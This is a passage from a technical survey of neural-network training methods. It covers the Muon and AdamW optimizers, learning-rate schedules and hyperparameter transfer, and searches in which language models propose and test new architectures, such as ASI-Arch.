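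In February 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI reported that Muon needed about half as much computation as AdamW, and used it to train Moonlight, a model with 16 billion weights. Moonshot had added weight decay to Muon. It had also scaled each update to match the typical size of AdamW's, so people could reuse learning rates they had tuned for AdamW. After orthogonalization, the typical entry of an update matrix is $1/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the larger of its two dimensions, so multiplying by $0.2\sqrt{d}$ gives a typical entry of 0.2 for a layer of any shape.

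Later in 2025 Moonshot trained Kimi K2, which has a trillion weights, using Muon with a safeguard that keeps attention scores from growing too large. Amsel and colleagues attribute this success partly to favourable circumstances. The software of the time happened to split the optimizer's data in a way that kept most matrices whole. Kimi K2 also had only one layer without experts, so most of its matrices were small. Moonshot divided the model among GPUs in a way that spread out the orthogonalization with little communication.

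### Comparisons with a well-tuned AdamW

Two independent teams published large comparisons of optimizers in September 2025. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested 11 optimizers on language models with 130 million to 1.2 billion weights. For the smaller models, they varied one setting at a time until no change helped, then fitted formulas to predict the best settings for larger models and longer runs.

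"Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them" (2025) found that many claimed speedups came from comparisons with a poorly tuned baseline. Several earlier papers had copied AdamW's learning rate from the GPT-3 recipe, and raising it alone made training of a 100-million-weight model about twice as fast. Against a well-tuned AdamW, no optimizer tested was more than 1.4 times as fast. The fastest were all matrix-based, including Muon and SOAP.

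The speedup also shrank as models grew, from up to 1.4 times at 130 million weights to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. At 1.2 billion, Muon was no longer clearly faster than the AdamW variant NAdamW, and its average score on ten language benchmarks was 66.98% against AdamW's 67.15%. These speedups are measured in training tokens rather than time, so if a matrix-based optimizer makes each step 10% longer, a speedup of 1.1 saves no time. Wen and colleagues predicted from 16 runs that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion weights with about 20 tokens per weight. The prediction is uncertain because a model that size is nearly six times as large as any they trained.

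Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained about 2,900 models with up to 720 million weights and got a different ranking. The best optimizers at the largest size were AdEMAMix, which adds a second, slower average to AdamW, and MARS, which reduces noise in the gradient. Muon with weight decay did consistently well. SOAP beat AdamW in short runs but fell behind it in long ones.

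Batch size may explain part of the disagreement. Semenov's team did its most thorough tuning with batches of about 16,000 and 131,000 tokens, while Wen's team used at least 400,000. Small batches give noisy gradients, which favours methods that average more. But MARS and AdEMAMix also led on models with 720 million weights trained with a million tokens per batch. Wen's team points out that the learning rates in those runs were lower than the best ones in its own tests. The team has an interest in that explanation, and nobody has rerun the larger experiment to check it.

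*OmniOpt* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark of models with up to a billion weights, also found no single best optimizer. Matrix-based optimizers carried over most reliably between architectures and tasks, but their steps took considerably longer, and rankings changed with model size and text length.

### NVIDIA's tests at larger batch sizes

In July 2026, NVIDIA published results for much larger models. Khona and colleagues compared Muon with AdamW on a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion weights, trained on 3 trillion tokens, and on one with 72 billion weights, trained on 1 trillion. They also compared SOAP with Muon on models of up to 30 billion weights. Their smallest standard batch was 25 million tokens, over 60 times the smallest in the tests by Wen's team.

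Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW on the 30-billion-weight model at the standard batch size. It also trained well with larger batches, while AdamW deteriorated. In the comparison between Muon and SOAP, both remained stable at 100 million tokens per batch. Stability at large batch sizes is useful because larger batches let more GPUs work in parallel. A run on a trillion tokens takes 40,000 steps with batches of 25 million tokens and 10,000 with batches of 100 million.

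On the 72-billion-weight model, Muon's loss was lower even though its batches were twice as large as AdamW's. The benchmark results were mixed:

| 72-billion-weight model | Muon, 50 million tokens per batch | AdamW, 25 million tokens per batch |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 74.9 | 74.6 |
| Coding, average | 63.5 | 59.0 |
| Mathematics, average | 80.8 | 84.0 |
| Common sense, average | 83.3 | 82.7 |

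The Muon run also started with small batches and enlarged them gradually, while the AdamW run did not, so the optimizer may not account for all of the improvement. NVIDIA transferred learning rates between optimizers by matching the size of their updates and used one value of weight decay throughout. Wen's team had warned against sharing settings in this way after finding that the best weight decay was about 0.1 for AdamW and 0.6 for Lion. The results are evidence against the prediction that Muon's advantage disappears at 7 billion weights, but they do not establish how large the advantage is over an equally well-tuned AdamW.

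SOAP's standard implementation updated the eigenvectors only every ten steps and left out the current gradient. The outdated eigenvectors made training diverge on a model with 8 billion weights. Khona and colleagues fixed this by updating them at every step with the current gradient, and also changed how SOAP estimates the row and column statistics. Their version had a slightly lower loss than Muon for most of a run on a 30-billion-weight model, and they recommend it where memory allows.

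A lower pretraining loss may not make a model better after fine-tuning. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, pretrained nearly 600 models of 30 million to 600 million weights and fine-tuned them on four datasets. They measured how well each model learned the new data and how much it forgot. Muon always gave the lower pretraining loss, but with enough pretraining data, the models pretrained with AdamW were better after fine-tuning. On a set of mathematical questions, AdamW overtook Muon at 320 pretraining tokens per weight for the smallest models and at 10 for the largest. Nobody has tested whether this pattern continues in models a thousand times larger.

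### Which optimizers developers use in late 2026

According to *DeepSeek-V4*, Muon trained most of the weights in both of DeepSeek's 2026 models. DeepSeek says it chose Muon for faster convergence and better stability. AdamW trained the word embeddings, the final prediction layer, the scaling weights in the normalization layers, and some small parts of the links between layers. Other Muon users divide the weights similarly, since a plain list of weights has no set of singular values for Muon to equalize. NVIDIA also found that Mamba-2's convolution filters trained better with AdamW.

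Amsel and colleagues name Kimi K2 and GLM-5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, among the open models that show a move towards Muon. Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and NVIDIA's original Nemotron 3 Nano were trained with AdamW. In July 2026, Khona and colleagues still described Adam-style optimizers as the most common choice for pretraining language models. Closed laboratories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, rarely disclose which optimizer they use for their largest models, so outsiders cannot tell how widely Muon has been adopted.

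### Whether theory produced Muon

People sometimes cite Muon as proof that theory beats search. The theory uses a linear approximation of the loss to find which update of a given size reduces it most. The best update depends on how size is measured. If size means the square root of the sum of squared entries, it is the rescaled gradient. If size means the largest entry, the best update keeps only signs, as Lion does. If size means the largest singular value, it is $UV^\top$, as in Muon. For the diagonal example, a gradient step of size 1 reduces the loss by $2.4 \times 0.96 + 0.7 \times 0.28 = 2.5$ units, while Muon's step reduces it by $2.4 + 0.7 = 3.1$.

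The largest singular value is a sensible measure of the size of a layer's update, because it limits how much the update can change the layer's output for an input of a given length. David Carlson and colleagues used updates based on this measure in 2015 for an older type of network. In 2024, Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse described Adam and Shampoo in the same terms, and the two also worked on Muon with Keller Jordan. Theory suggested Muon's operation, but it was chosen and refined by trial and error in Jordan's speed contests, including the NanoGPT speedrun.

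Recent experiments suggest the theory does not explain why Muon works. *Muon is Not That Special* (Shumaylov, Da Costa and colleagues, 2026) tested a family of updates called Freon that raises each singular value $\sigma$ to the power $1 - 2c$. Gradient descent corresponds to $c = 0$ and Muon to $c = 1/2$. On models the size of GPT-2, the best values of $c$ lay between 1/2 and 1, where the weakest directions get the largest updates. With $c = 2/3$, the singular values 2.4 and 0.7 become 0.75 and 1.13 before rescaling. Versions of the size argument that depend only on singular values cannot produce such an update, because their solutions never reverse the order of the singular values.

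Shumaylov and colleagues also built a deliberately absurd optimizer, Kaon, that replaces the singular values with random numbers. It closely matched Muon. Deleting the largest 5% of singular values improved on gradient descent but did not match Muon. They conclude that Muon works well because its updates make a good step size easy to choose, and that equal singular values are not essential. *Does Muon Need Fine-Grained Spectral Shaping?* (2026) lists several other optimizers with unequal values that also work.

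These tests used small models, and NVIDIA found mild evidence the other way on a model with 30 billion weights, where exact orthogonalization gave a slightly lower loss than the Newton-Schulz approximation. Kaon and Freon keep the directions $U$ and $V$ of the averaged gradient, so their success does not mean that any random update would work. Like Muon, they work on the whole matrix and stop a few strong directions from dominating the step.

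### Why a short formula worked on larger models

Muon's formula fixes the size of its update. The update stays the same if every gradient becomes 1,000 times larger, and for a $d \times d$ layer its typical entry is $1/\sqrt{d}$ whatever the data. Engineers can therefore calculate how to rescale the update for a layer larger than any they have tested. A learned optimizer has to learn such properties from examples unless people build them in, as they did for Celo2.

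An optimizer with few settings is also easier to adapt to a new scale. In tests by Wen and colleagues, the learning rate was the only Muon setting whose best value changed noticeably with model size or run length, while AdamW had four such settings. A formula fitted on smaller models still predicted those four well enough that, at 1.2 billion weights, AdamW's loss came within 0.003 of the best result from a full set of trials. VeLO had no comparable settings that users could adjust for a new scale.

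People can also see which part of a short formula needs changing. The original Muon applied no weight decay to its matrices, and Semenov and colleagues found that it got worse relative to other optimizers as models grew. Adding weight decay, as Moonshot had done, fixed this. Finding an equivalent fault among the thousands of weights in a learned optimizer would be much harder, and the usual fix is to repeat the meta-training.

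A short formula does not guarantee success, however. Sophia, a human-designed optimizer from 2023 with a claimed twofold speedup, gave no significant gain in the tests by Wen's team and diverged in some of Semenov's tests. Lion, which came from an automated search, has a formula as short as Muon's, but its disadvantage relative to AdamW grew with model size in both comparisons.

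## Learning-rate schedules and hyperparameters

With both AdamW and Muon, people must choose the learning rate and its schedule, which is the plan for how it changes over a training run. The learning rate is one of many hyperparameters, the settings people choose before training. Others include the batch size and weight decay.

### Common schedules

A high learning rate makes fast progress, but its steps are too large for the weights to settle. *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (Wen, 2024) describes the loss as a valley with a river at the bottom. At a high rate, the weights bounce between the valley's sides while moving quickly downstream. When the rate falls, the bouncing dies down and the loss drops sharply. Most schedules therefore end with a low rate. They also begin with a warmup, in which the rate rises from near zero, typically over the first 1–5% of steps. In tests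 for *YuLan-Mini* (2024), an open language model, longer warmups made training more stable.

For years the usual choice after warmup was cosine decay. With $T$ steps in total and $T_w$ of warmup, the learning rate at step $t$ is

$$\eta_t = \begin{cases} \eta_{\max}\, t/T_w & t \le T_w \\ \eta_{\min} + \tfrac{1}{2}(\eta_{\max}-\eta_{\min})\left(1+\cos\left(\pi\,\frac{t-T_w}{T-T_w}\right)\right) & t > T_w \end{cases}$$

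Cosine decay works well only if the team knows the length of the run in advance. With 100,000 steps, a warmup of 2,000 and a final rate of zero, the learning rate is still at half its peak at step 51,000. Stopping there ends training before the model has converged, while continuing past step 100,000 requires raising the rate again.

Warmup-stable-decay (WSD), which *Power Scheduler* (2024) credits to the language model MiniCPM, avoids this. With a linear decay over the last $T_d$ steps, it is

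$$\eta_t = \begin{cases} \eta_{\max}\, t/T_w & t \le T_w \\ \eta_{\max} & T_w < t \le T - T_d \\ \eta_{\max}\,(T-t)/T_d & t > T - T_d \end{cases}$$

The middle phase does not depend on $T$, so a team can start the decay at any time, or decay a saved copy of the weights while continuing the main run. Suppose the team wants finished models after 100,000, 200,000 and 400,000 steps. Cosine decay needs three separate runs, or 700,000 steps. With WSD and a decay over the last 20%, one main run of 320,000 steps provides the starting points for all three decays, which add 140,000 steps, for a total of 460,000. This flexibility is valuable because the stable phase of a large run often lasts weeks or months, according to *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026). *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (2026) names DeepSeek and Kimi among the recent users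 of WSD.

The warmup-stable-decay (WSD) schedule seems to lose little quality compared with cosine. In small-model tests for *IMU-1* (2026), WSD with a 20% decay ended at a training loss of 3.125, the same as cosine. Decays of 10% and 30% ended at 3.234 and 3.172. Every loss is a multiple of 1/64 before rounding, which suggests low-precision logging that could hide a small difference between WSD and cosine. The 10% decay did worse than no decay at all (3.188), so noise probably affected the ranking.

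### Bayesian optimization, Hyperband and population-based training

AutoML researchers had methods for choosing such settings well before they searched for architectures. One of them, Bayesian optimization, starts by training a network with each of a few random settings. It then fits a statistical model to the results, which predicts the scores of untried settings and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. It tries the setting with the largest expected improvement over the best so far, updates the model and repeats. Each choice depends on finished runs, so the method is slow when a run takes months.

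*Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) keeps random sampling but stops poor runs early. In the paper's example, 81 random settings each train for one pass through the data. The best 27 then train for three passes, the best nine for nine, the best three for 27 and the best one for 81. Each round uses 81 passes, so the whole elimination uses as much computation as five full 81-pass runs. Some good settings start slowly, so Hyperband repeats the procedure with fewer candidates and longer first rounds. The last repetition trains five settings in full, with no elimination. In total, Hyperband uses as much computation as 21 full runs.

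On three small image datasets, Hyperband was over 20 times faster than random search, though Bayesian optimization with early stopping did better on one of them. The two ideas also combine well. *Hyperparameter optimization in deep multi-target prediction* (2022) describes a version of Hyperband in which a statistical model picks the candidates.

Population-based training, the method behind Population Based Augmentation, can produce a whole schedule. In *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) trained 32 translation Transformers in parallel for 400,000 steps. Every 2,000 steps, weaker networks could copy stronger ones and vary their settings. The result scored 22.65 BLEU, compared with 22.30 for settings tuned heavily by hand and with Bayesian optimization. The learning-rate schedule found by population-based training closely resembled the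 hand-made one, starting low, then jumping and gradually decaying.

This method takes no longer than one run, but it multiplies the computation by the number of networks. Jaderberg and colleagues found that populations of ten or fewer often did worse, and that 20 to 40 were enough for consistent gains. This is not feasible for the largest language models. *Deriving Hyperparameter Scaling Laws via Modern Optimization Theory* (2026) puts the largest training budgets at $5 \times 10^{26}$ arithmetic operations, so 21 full runs would take about $10^{28}$.

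Hyperband and population-based training also compare unfinished runs, which is risky for learning rates. A network whose learning rate has just dropped has a lower loss at that moment, even if a higher rate would have led to a lower loss by the end of training.

### Tuning a small model for a large one with μP

The best learning rate usually changes with model size, so tuning a small model and copying its settings to a larger one can work poorly. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) shows this with a simple image classifier. As the network's width (the number of units per layer) grew from 256 to 8,192, the best rate changed by about a factor of ten, and the narrowest network's best rate gave very poor results on the widest.

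With Adam, the learning rate for hidden layers has to shrink as a network gets wider. Suppose a hidden unit has $n$ inputs of size about 1. Its starting weights are random, so their contributions partly cancel and the sum grows only as $\sqrt{n}$. Adam then moves each weight by about the learning rate $\eta$ in the direction that reduces the loss, so the changes reinforce each other and one step can change the unit's output by about $n\eta$. With $\eta = 0.001$, this change is 0.26 at width 256 and 4.1 at width 4,096. To keep it constant, the learning rate has to be proportional to $1/n$.

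Lowering the rate for the whole network would leave the word embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words at the input) almost untrained, because they change by the same amount per step at any width. *Tensor Programs V* therefore gives separate rules for different layers, which together make up the Maximal Update Parametrization, or μP. μLO uses the same rules.

The paper's largest test applied μP to a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion weights and a width of 4,096. The team reduced the width to 256, which left about 40 million weights, and ran a random search over six hyperparameters. Of the 467 training runs, each on 4 billion or 16 billion tokens, 101 diverged. The team then chose a learning rate of 0.006. The table shows the result of applying one form of the μP rules to that value, with the narrow model as the reference.

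| Quantity | Rule for Adam | Width 256 | Width 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate, hidden matrices | $\propto 1/n$ | 0.006 | 0.000375 |
| Learning rate, embeddings, biases and output layer | constant | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| Spread of starting hidden weights, relative | $\propto 1/\sqrt{n}$ | 1 | 0.25 |
| Multiplier on the output layer, relative | $\propto 1/n$ | 1 | 0.0625 |

The estimated change in a hidden unit's output is then the same at both widths, since 256 × 0.006 and 4,096 × 0.000375 both equal about 1.5. Using the learning rate of 0.006 in the wide model's hidden layers would raise the estimated change to about 25. μP also divides attention scores by the head size instead of its square root, which matters if the head size grows.

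The search used about 7% as much computation as training the large μP model on 300 billion tokens. That model reached a validation loss of 1.98, against 2.03 for a new baseline trained with GPT-3's original settings, and did about as well as the published 13-billion-parameter GPT-3. The paper acknowledges two flaws in the comparison with the new baseline. The baseline used a different position-encoding method by mistake, and it was trained with 16-bit arithmetic, while the μP model needed 32-bit to avoid diverging.

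A smaller translation experiment was better controlled. The team gave both searches the same amount of computation, enough to test 64 settings on a quarter-width model or five on the full model, and repeated each search 25 times. The median BLEU score was 35.33 when settings were transferred from the smaller model with μP and 35.00 when the full model was tuned directly. Copying the settings without μP made training diverge. The software's default settings, which people had presumably tuned with care, scored 35.40, so the μP search saved work but did not improve on them.

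μP does not cover everything. Settings that mainly prevent overfitting, such as dropout and weight decay, transferred poorly because their best values also depend on the amount of data. The theory covers only width. Transfer across depth, batch size and run length worked in many experiments, but not in all of them.

### Fitted laws for learning rate and batch size

Many teams instead train small models with many combinations of learning rate and batch size, fit a formula to the best combination at each size, and extrapolate to larger models. In *Predictable Scale* (2025), the best learning rate depends on both the number of weights $N$ and the number of training tokens $D$, while the best batch size depends mainly on $D$.

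*Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) gives exponents for the learning rate at a fixed batch size:

$$\eta_{\text{best}} \propto N^{-0.54}\, D^{-0.25}$$

A model with ten times as many weights should use 0.29 times the learning rate, and ten times as much data multiplies the rate by a further 0.56. The effect of data was much weaker with large batches, which also allowed higher rates. At a fixed depth, the number of weights $N$ grows roughly with the square of the width, so μP's rule for hidden layers scales the learning rate as $N^{-0.5}$. The measured exponent is close to this, although it is for a single rate used across the whole model.

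Theory can also supply part of such a law. *Deriving Hyperparameter Scaling Laws via Modern Optimization Theory* recovers a rule that practitioners already used. When momentum is fixed, the learning rate grows with the square root of the batch size, so quadrupling the batch size doubles the learning rate.

The fitted laws narrow the choice of learning rate but do not settle it, because they do not agree closely with each other. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), which describes a model with 80 billion weights, fitted its law to models with about 5 billion and 10 billion weights trained on up to 600 billion tokens. For batches of 33 million tokens, the law gave a learning rate of 0.00051. A formula from another model, Laguna, gave 0.00016, or about 0.00032 after a rough correction for its different schedule. Both models used Muon. The AliceAI paper also found that its own law depended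 strongly on the formula it fitted and the text it used to measure the loss.

### Schedule-free optimizers

Another option is to remove the decay. Schedule-free training, which won a category of the 2024 AlgoPerf competition, averages the weights over the run instead of lowering the learning rate. It keeps a fast-moving copy $z$ and an average $x$, and computes gradients at a point $y$ between them:

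$$y_t = (1-\beta)\,z_t + \beta x_t, \qquad z_{t+1} = z_t - \gamma\, G(y_t), \qquad x_{t+1} = (1-c_{t+1})\,x_t + c_{t+1}\, z_{t+1}$$

Here $G$ is the update from an optimizer such as AdamW, $\gamma$ is its learning rate, and $\beta$ is usually about 0.9. The weight $c_t$ shrinks roughly as $1/t$, so $x$ averages the whole run. In Wen's picture, averaging points from both sides of the valley gives a point near the river. The average $x$ is the finished model and can be used at any step.

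The first version of the schedule-free method still depended partly on run length. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) reports that a schedule with a final decay matched or outperformed it on a 210-million-parameter model. With one choice of momentum settings, the schedule-free loss rose towards the end of training, and the best settings may depend on run length. The method also performed worse than AdamW at large batch sizes.

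Defazio (2026), in *ScheduleFree+*, traced the batch-size problem to the removal of AdamW's momentum, which he and his colleagues had dropped to save memory, and he restored it. *Through the River* (2025) had proposed a separate setting for the averaging window, but this helped less in Defazio's tests. On a model with 500 million weights and 1,000 training tokens per weight, his new version reached the same loss as the best schedule with 31% less training. At 20 to 100 tokens per weight, it gave no advantage in final loss. Defazio also tested a version that calculates its own learning rate from the current loss and gradient. Both versions are also human designs, and both still need a warmup.

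### Learned schedules

Researchers have also trained small networks to control the learning rate. Shang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SOLAR*, start from an ordinary schedule and let the network make limited corrections to it. For each weight tensor $g$, the rate is

$$\eta_{t,g} = \eta^{\text{base}}_{t,g}\, \exp(\alpha\, a_{t,g}), \qquad -1 < a_{t,g} < 1$$

where $a$ is the network's output and $\alpha$ limits the size of the correction. The inputs include the progress of the run, the recent loss, and the size of the tensor's weights and gradients. Reinforcement learning trains the controller during the run it is adjusting, and a safety rule returns to a saved copy if the loss jumps. The table gives validation perplexity for models with a billion weights.

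| Schedule | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 16.52 | 14.36 |
| WSD | 16.29 | 14.31 |
| Schedule-free | 16.45 | not tested |
| AutoLRS (Bayesian optimization over short stretches) | 19.08 | 16.46 |
| SOLAR, learned during the run | 14.83 | 13.79 |
| SOLAR, learned on a model with 60 million weights | 14.63 | 13.54 |

AutoLRS did much worse than a cosine schedule, which fits the concern that short trials favour the wrong rates. SOLAR's improvement over cosine with Muon grew from 2% at 60 million weights to 4% at a billion, whereas the advantage of most learned designs shrinks as models grow. The controller trained on the small model also worked when the base rate was halved or doubled, and it added less than 1% to the running time.

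The results again depended partly on human design. On a model with 130 million weights, a controller that built its own schedule step by step reached a perplexity of 27.1, worse than cosine's 24.5. Limited corrections to a human schedule lowered perplexity to 23.7, and separate corrections for each tensor lowered it to 22.9. People had also set the step size and schedule for Celo2. All the SOLAR results come from its developers, who tested only one larger model, a mixture of experts with 3 billion weights. Many optimizer speedups have shrunk against better-tuned baselines, so a 10% gain over AdamW with cosine needs an independent retest.

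Language-model agents can also tune settings, but their trials cost money. In *LLMZero* (2026), one autonomous agent working on reinforcement learning for language models cost $635 to $1,146 in model fees per task, so the team limited it to six to nine training runs instead of 16.

### Hand-tuned, searched or learned

A learning rate from a fitted law counts as searched by the standard applied to architectures. People choose the form of the law and the range of trials, but a program calculates the best value from the measured losses, much as Bayesian optimization does with its statistical model. The μP result for GPT-3 is mixed because the candidates came from random search, people picked a value from the results, and human-derived rules adapted it to the large model. Neither method is learned in the sense that VeLO or SOLAR is. A fitted law has only a few coefficients, and people designed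 the schedule it applies to.

Automated search has been used on large models, but only to set a few hyperparameters, such as the learning rate. A learning rate is easier to transfer from small models to large ones than an architecture is, because the loss changes smoothly with the learning rate and a short formula can roughly describe how its best value changes with model size. Nobody has a comparable formula for how the best arrangement of layers changes with size.

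## Language models that write architectures, 2023–2026

In 2023, researchers began using language models to propose architectures by writing and editing code. Most earlier searches had picked parts from a human-written list. AutoML-Zero and Primer had already searched over programs, but they changed the programs at random, and most random programs are useless. A language model trained on published code and papers proposes changes that are much more likely to run, and it can add parts that are not on any such list.

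### The search loop

*EvoPrompting* (2023) defines the task as finding a piece of code $c$ that maximizes a score, $\text{EVAL}(c, D)$. The evaluation trains the network that the code describes on a dataset $D$, and the score can combine accuracy with other properties. One of the three developers was David So, who had also worked on the Evolved Transformer and Primer. The search repeats five steps:

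1. It selects a few earlier designs with good scores as parents.
2. It puts their code into a prompt, and a language model writes a new variant.
3. It trains the new network.
4. It scores the result.
5. It stores the code and the score, so that the design can become a parent later.

EvoPrompting also tuned the language model on the results between rounds. The paper reported small networks that beat the best published ones on 21 of 30 algorithmic reasoning tasks while being about the same size.

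The code that language models write often fails to run, especially if the model is small. In *From Memorization to Creativity*, Khalid, Ignatov and Timofte (2026) repeatedly fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on its own successful designs for CIFAR-10. Over 22 rounds, about half of its programs worked. The average accuracy of the working networks after one pass through the data rose from 28% to 49%, but the researchers do not claim that any of them would beat a human design after full training.

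Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) applies the same loop to algorithms in general. People mark which parts of a program may change and supply code that scores the result. Gemini models then propose edits to programs drawn from a database, and the system tests each new version and stores the promising ones.

AlphaEvolve's best-known contribution to AI training was a better rule for splitting up large matrix multiplications in a kernel, a low-level program that runs on the chip. Google reported that the kernel became 23% faster on average and that Gemini's training time fell by 1%. A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast takes 19% less time, so by these figures it had accounted for about 5% of the training time. The new rule did not change Gemini's architecture, because the kernel still computes the same products.

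### ASI-Arch

*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-Arch, the largest published architecture search using language models. The language-modelling conference COLM accepted the paper in 2026. An early version presented the system as artificial superintelligence for AI research, but the later abstract omits that claim.

ASI-Arch looked for improvements to DeltaNet, a human-designed form of linear attention. DeltaNet stores what it has read in a matrix $S$ of fixed size, which it updates for each token:

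$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta_t \big(v_t - S_{t-1} k_t\big) k_t^\top$$

Here $k_t$ is the token's key, $v_t$ is its value, and $\beta_t$ sets the strength of the update. The product $S_{t-1} k_t$ is what the memory currently returns for that key, so the layer writes only the error, the difference between $v_t$ and that product. If $\beta_t$ is 1 and the key has length 1, the updated memory returns exactly $v_t$ for the key.

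In each round, a language model sees one parent from the ten best designs so far and four others ranked 11th to 50th. It also receives three entries from a collection of about 150, which the team had distilled from roughly 100 papers on linear attention. It then writes a new design and its code together. Automatic checks reject near-copies of earlier ideas and code that lets the network see later tokens. A second module trains the network, and a third writes an analysis for later rounds. The score is

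$$\text{Fitness} = \tfrac{1}{3}\big[\sigma(\Delta_{\text{loss}}) + \sigma(\Delta_{\text{benchmark}}) + J\big]$$

where the two $\Delta$ terms are improvements over DeltaNet, $\sigma$ compresses large values, and $J$ is a mark between 0 and 1 from another language model for qualities such as novelty and elegance. After about 900 experiments, the compressed terms changed little between good designs, so the judge's mark counted for more. Xu and colleagues intended this, to encourage variety.

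The search had three stages:

1. The system trained 1,773 designs with 20 million weights each on a billion tokens. Of these, 1,350 beat DeltaNet and passed the other filters.
2. The team retrained about 150 of them with 340 million weights, again on a billion tokens, and counted 105 as better than the state of the art.
3. It trained five finalists with 1.3 billion weights on 15 billion tokens.

The work took about 20,000 GPU-hours (830 GPU-days) in total, less than half as much as NASNet's search. Each final run used nearly 1,000 times as much computation as a first-stage trial, by the usual estimate of weights multiplied by tokens. The table gives average accuracy in per cent at the final size.

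| Model | Eight benchmarks used in the search | Six new benchmarks | All 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 55.76 | 44.74 | 51.04 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 55.09 | 44.28 | 50.46 |
| Mamba2 | 56.47 | 44.61 | 51.38 |
| FusionGatedFIRNet, the best finalist | 57.28 | 44.99 | 52.01 |
| Average of the five finalists | 56.53 | 45.03 | 51.60 |

The best finalist gained 0.97 points over DeltaNet, while Mamba2, the strongest human design in the comparison, gained 0.34.

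### Selection and noise in ASI-Arch's margin

Picking winners from 1,773 candidates favours lucky ones, as the earlier calculation of seed noise showed. ASI-Arch's stages reduce this bias, because a design that scored well by chance at 20 million weights had to succeed again in a new training run. But reporting the best of the five finalists reintroduces some of it. The finalists' overall averages have a standard deviation of 0.34 points. If they differed only by chance, the best would on average score 0.39 points above their mean, close to the 0.41 by which FusionGatedFIRNet exceeded it.

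The average finalist is therefore a fairer guide. It scored 0.56 points higher than DeltaNet and 0.22 higher than Mamba2. If the baselines' scores vary by chance as much as the finalists' do, the standard error of each difference is about 0.37 points, and neither gap is clearly above zero. That standard error is probably too large, since some of the spread between finalists must reflect real differences in quality.

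The baselines also suggest that the averages are noisy. Gated DeltaNet, which its designers presented as an improvement on DeltaNet, averaged 0.58 points lower. Most of that gap comes from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where it scored 6.6 points lower. Without BoolQ, the gap would be 0.12 points.

Overfitting to the benchmarks is another possible cause. FusionGatedFIRNet gained 1.52 points on the benchmarks used during the search but only 0.25 on the new ones. However, Mamba2, which ASI-Arch did not design, also did better on the search benchmarks, so the new ones may just be worse at separating these models.

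The best evidence for a real improvement is perplexity on the WikiText dataset. All five finalists had lower perplexity than DeltaNet, and the best scored 15.77, compared with 17.00 for DeltaNet and 16.66 for Mamba2. But the finalists may have used more computation. They add several parallel paths to DeltaNet, and during the search, the system stopped a candidate for slowness only if it took more than twice as long to train as the baseline.

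Xu and colleagues ran a shorter search twice with another language model, and its score rose at nearly the same rate both times. This shows that the search process is repeatable, but it does not test the five finalists. The code and all 105 designs are public, so another group could retrain the finalists with several seeds, but no independent retest seems to have appeared.

### Proposals close to familiar designs

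Language models can write almost any network, but they tend to propose variations on known ones. When Xu and colleagues had a language model classify the origin of each design idea in ASI-Arch, it traced 51.7% to the papers supplied to the system. All five finalists use gates or routers to combine several paths, and both components are common in human designs.

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) describes an agent that ran roughly 100 experiments over ten weeks, using about 2,400 GPU-hours, on an unusual vision Transformer in which attention compares channels instead of positions. The agent raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 69.7% to 96.6%. About 80% of that gain came from its first change, which added a feed-forward block, a component the original 2017 Transformer already had. The network also grew from 1.7 million to 5.8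 million weights.

Progress nearly stopped after 13 experiments. Of the next 29 proposals, six helped, by an average of 0.17 points. People then gave the agent access to published papers and explicit permission to change code, and the share of proposals that changed the code rose from 5% to 76%. The agent kept returning to a few well-known papers, and it always built on its current best design. Late in the project, it repeatedly noted that it should try a fundamentally different operation, then proposed another variation on the operation it was already using.

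Safdar and Saadeldin blame most of this caution on their own procedure, which kept a change only if it improved the current best network and so rejected any idea that needed two steps to produce a gain. They also think the language model contributed, because it avoided bold proposals after one had failed. With only one run of one agent, they could not measure the two causes separately.

Yoshimura, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent*, tested the effect of taking decisions away from the language model. Each search produced 100 image classifiers and trained each for one pass through a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Starting from a small MobileNetV3 with 24.2% accuracy, a language model that wrote the designs freely reached 28.6%. It reached 33.4% when it could only choose from a set of structured edits, and 36.2% when an ordinary program chose the direction of each edit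 and the language model filled in the rest. Repeating kinds of edit that had worked before, chosen by a statistical rule, raised accuracy to 40.8%.

These experiments used a language model with only 8 billion weights, and a stronger one might need less control. The search also relied on about 1,400 modules extracted from software libraries. The full method reached 33.2% when limited to basic operations and MobileNetV3's own parts.

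Liu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, tried another way to make the proposals more varied. They ran 16 copies of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and gave each a written background in a different field, such as dynamical systems or Bayesian filtering. The copies kept private notes but shared their results. Without the different backgrounds, the search stopped improving early.

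### Random baselines

When the search space is all possible code, a random-search baseline is hard to define because almost no random program works. One substitute is to ask the same language model for an equal number of designs without showing it any results. EvoPrompting outperformed plain prompting in a similar comparison on a small classification task. ASI-Arch's results show why such a baseline is needed. About three quarters of its first-stage designs passed the filters, which included a requirement to beat DeltaNet, and the number of designs later counted as state of the art grew almost linearly with the number of experiments. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that more computation reliably brings more discoveries, but a constant success rate would produce the same line even if the system learned nothing from earlier results.

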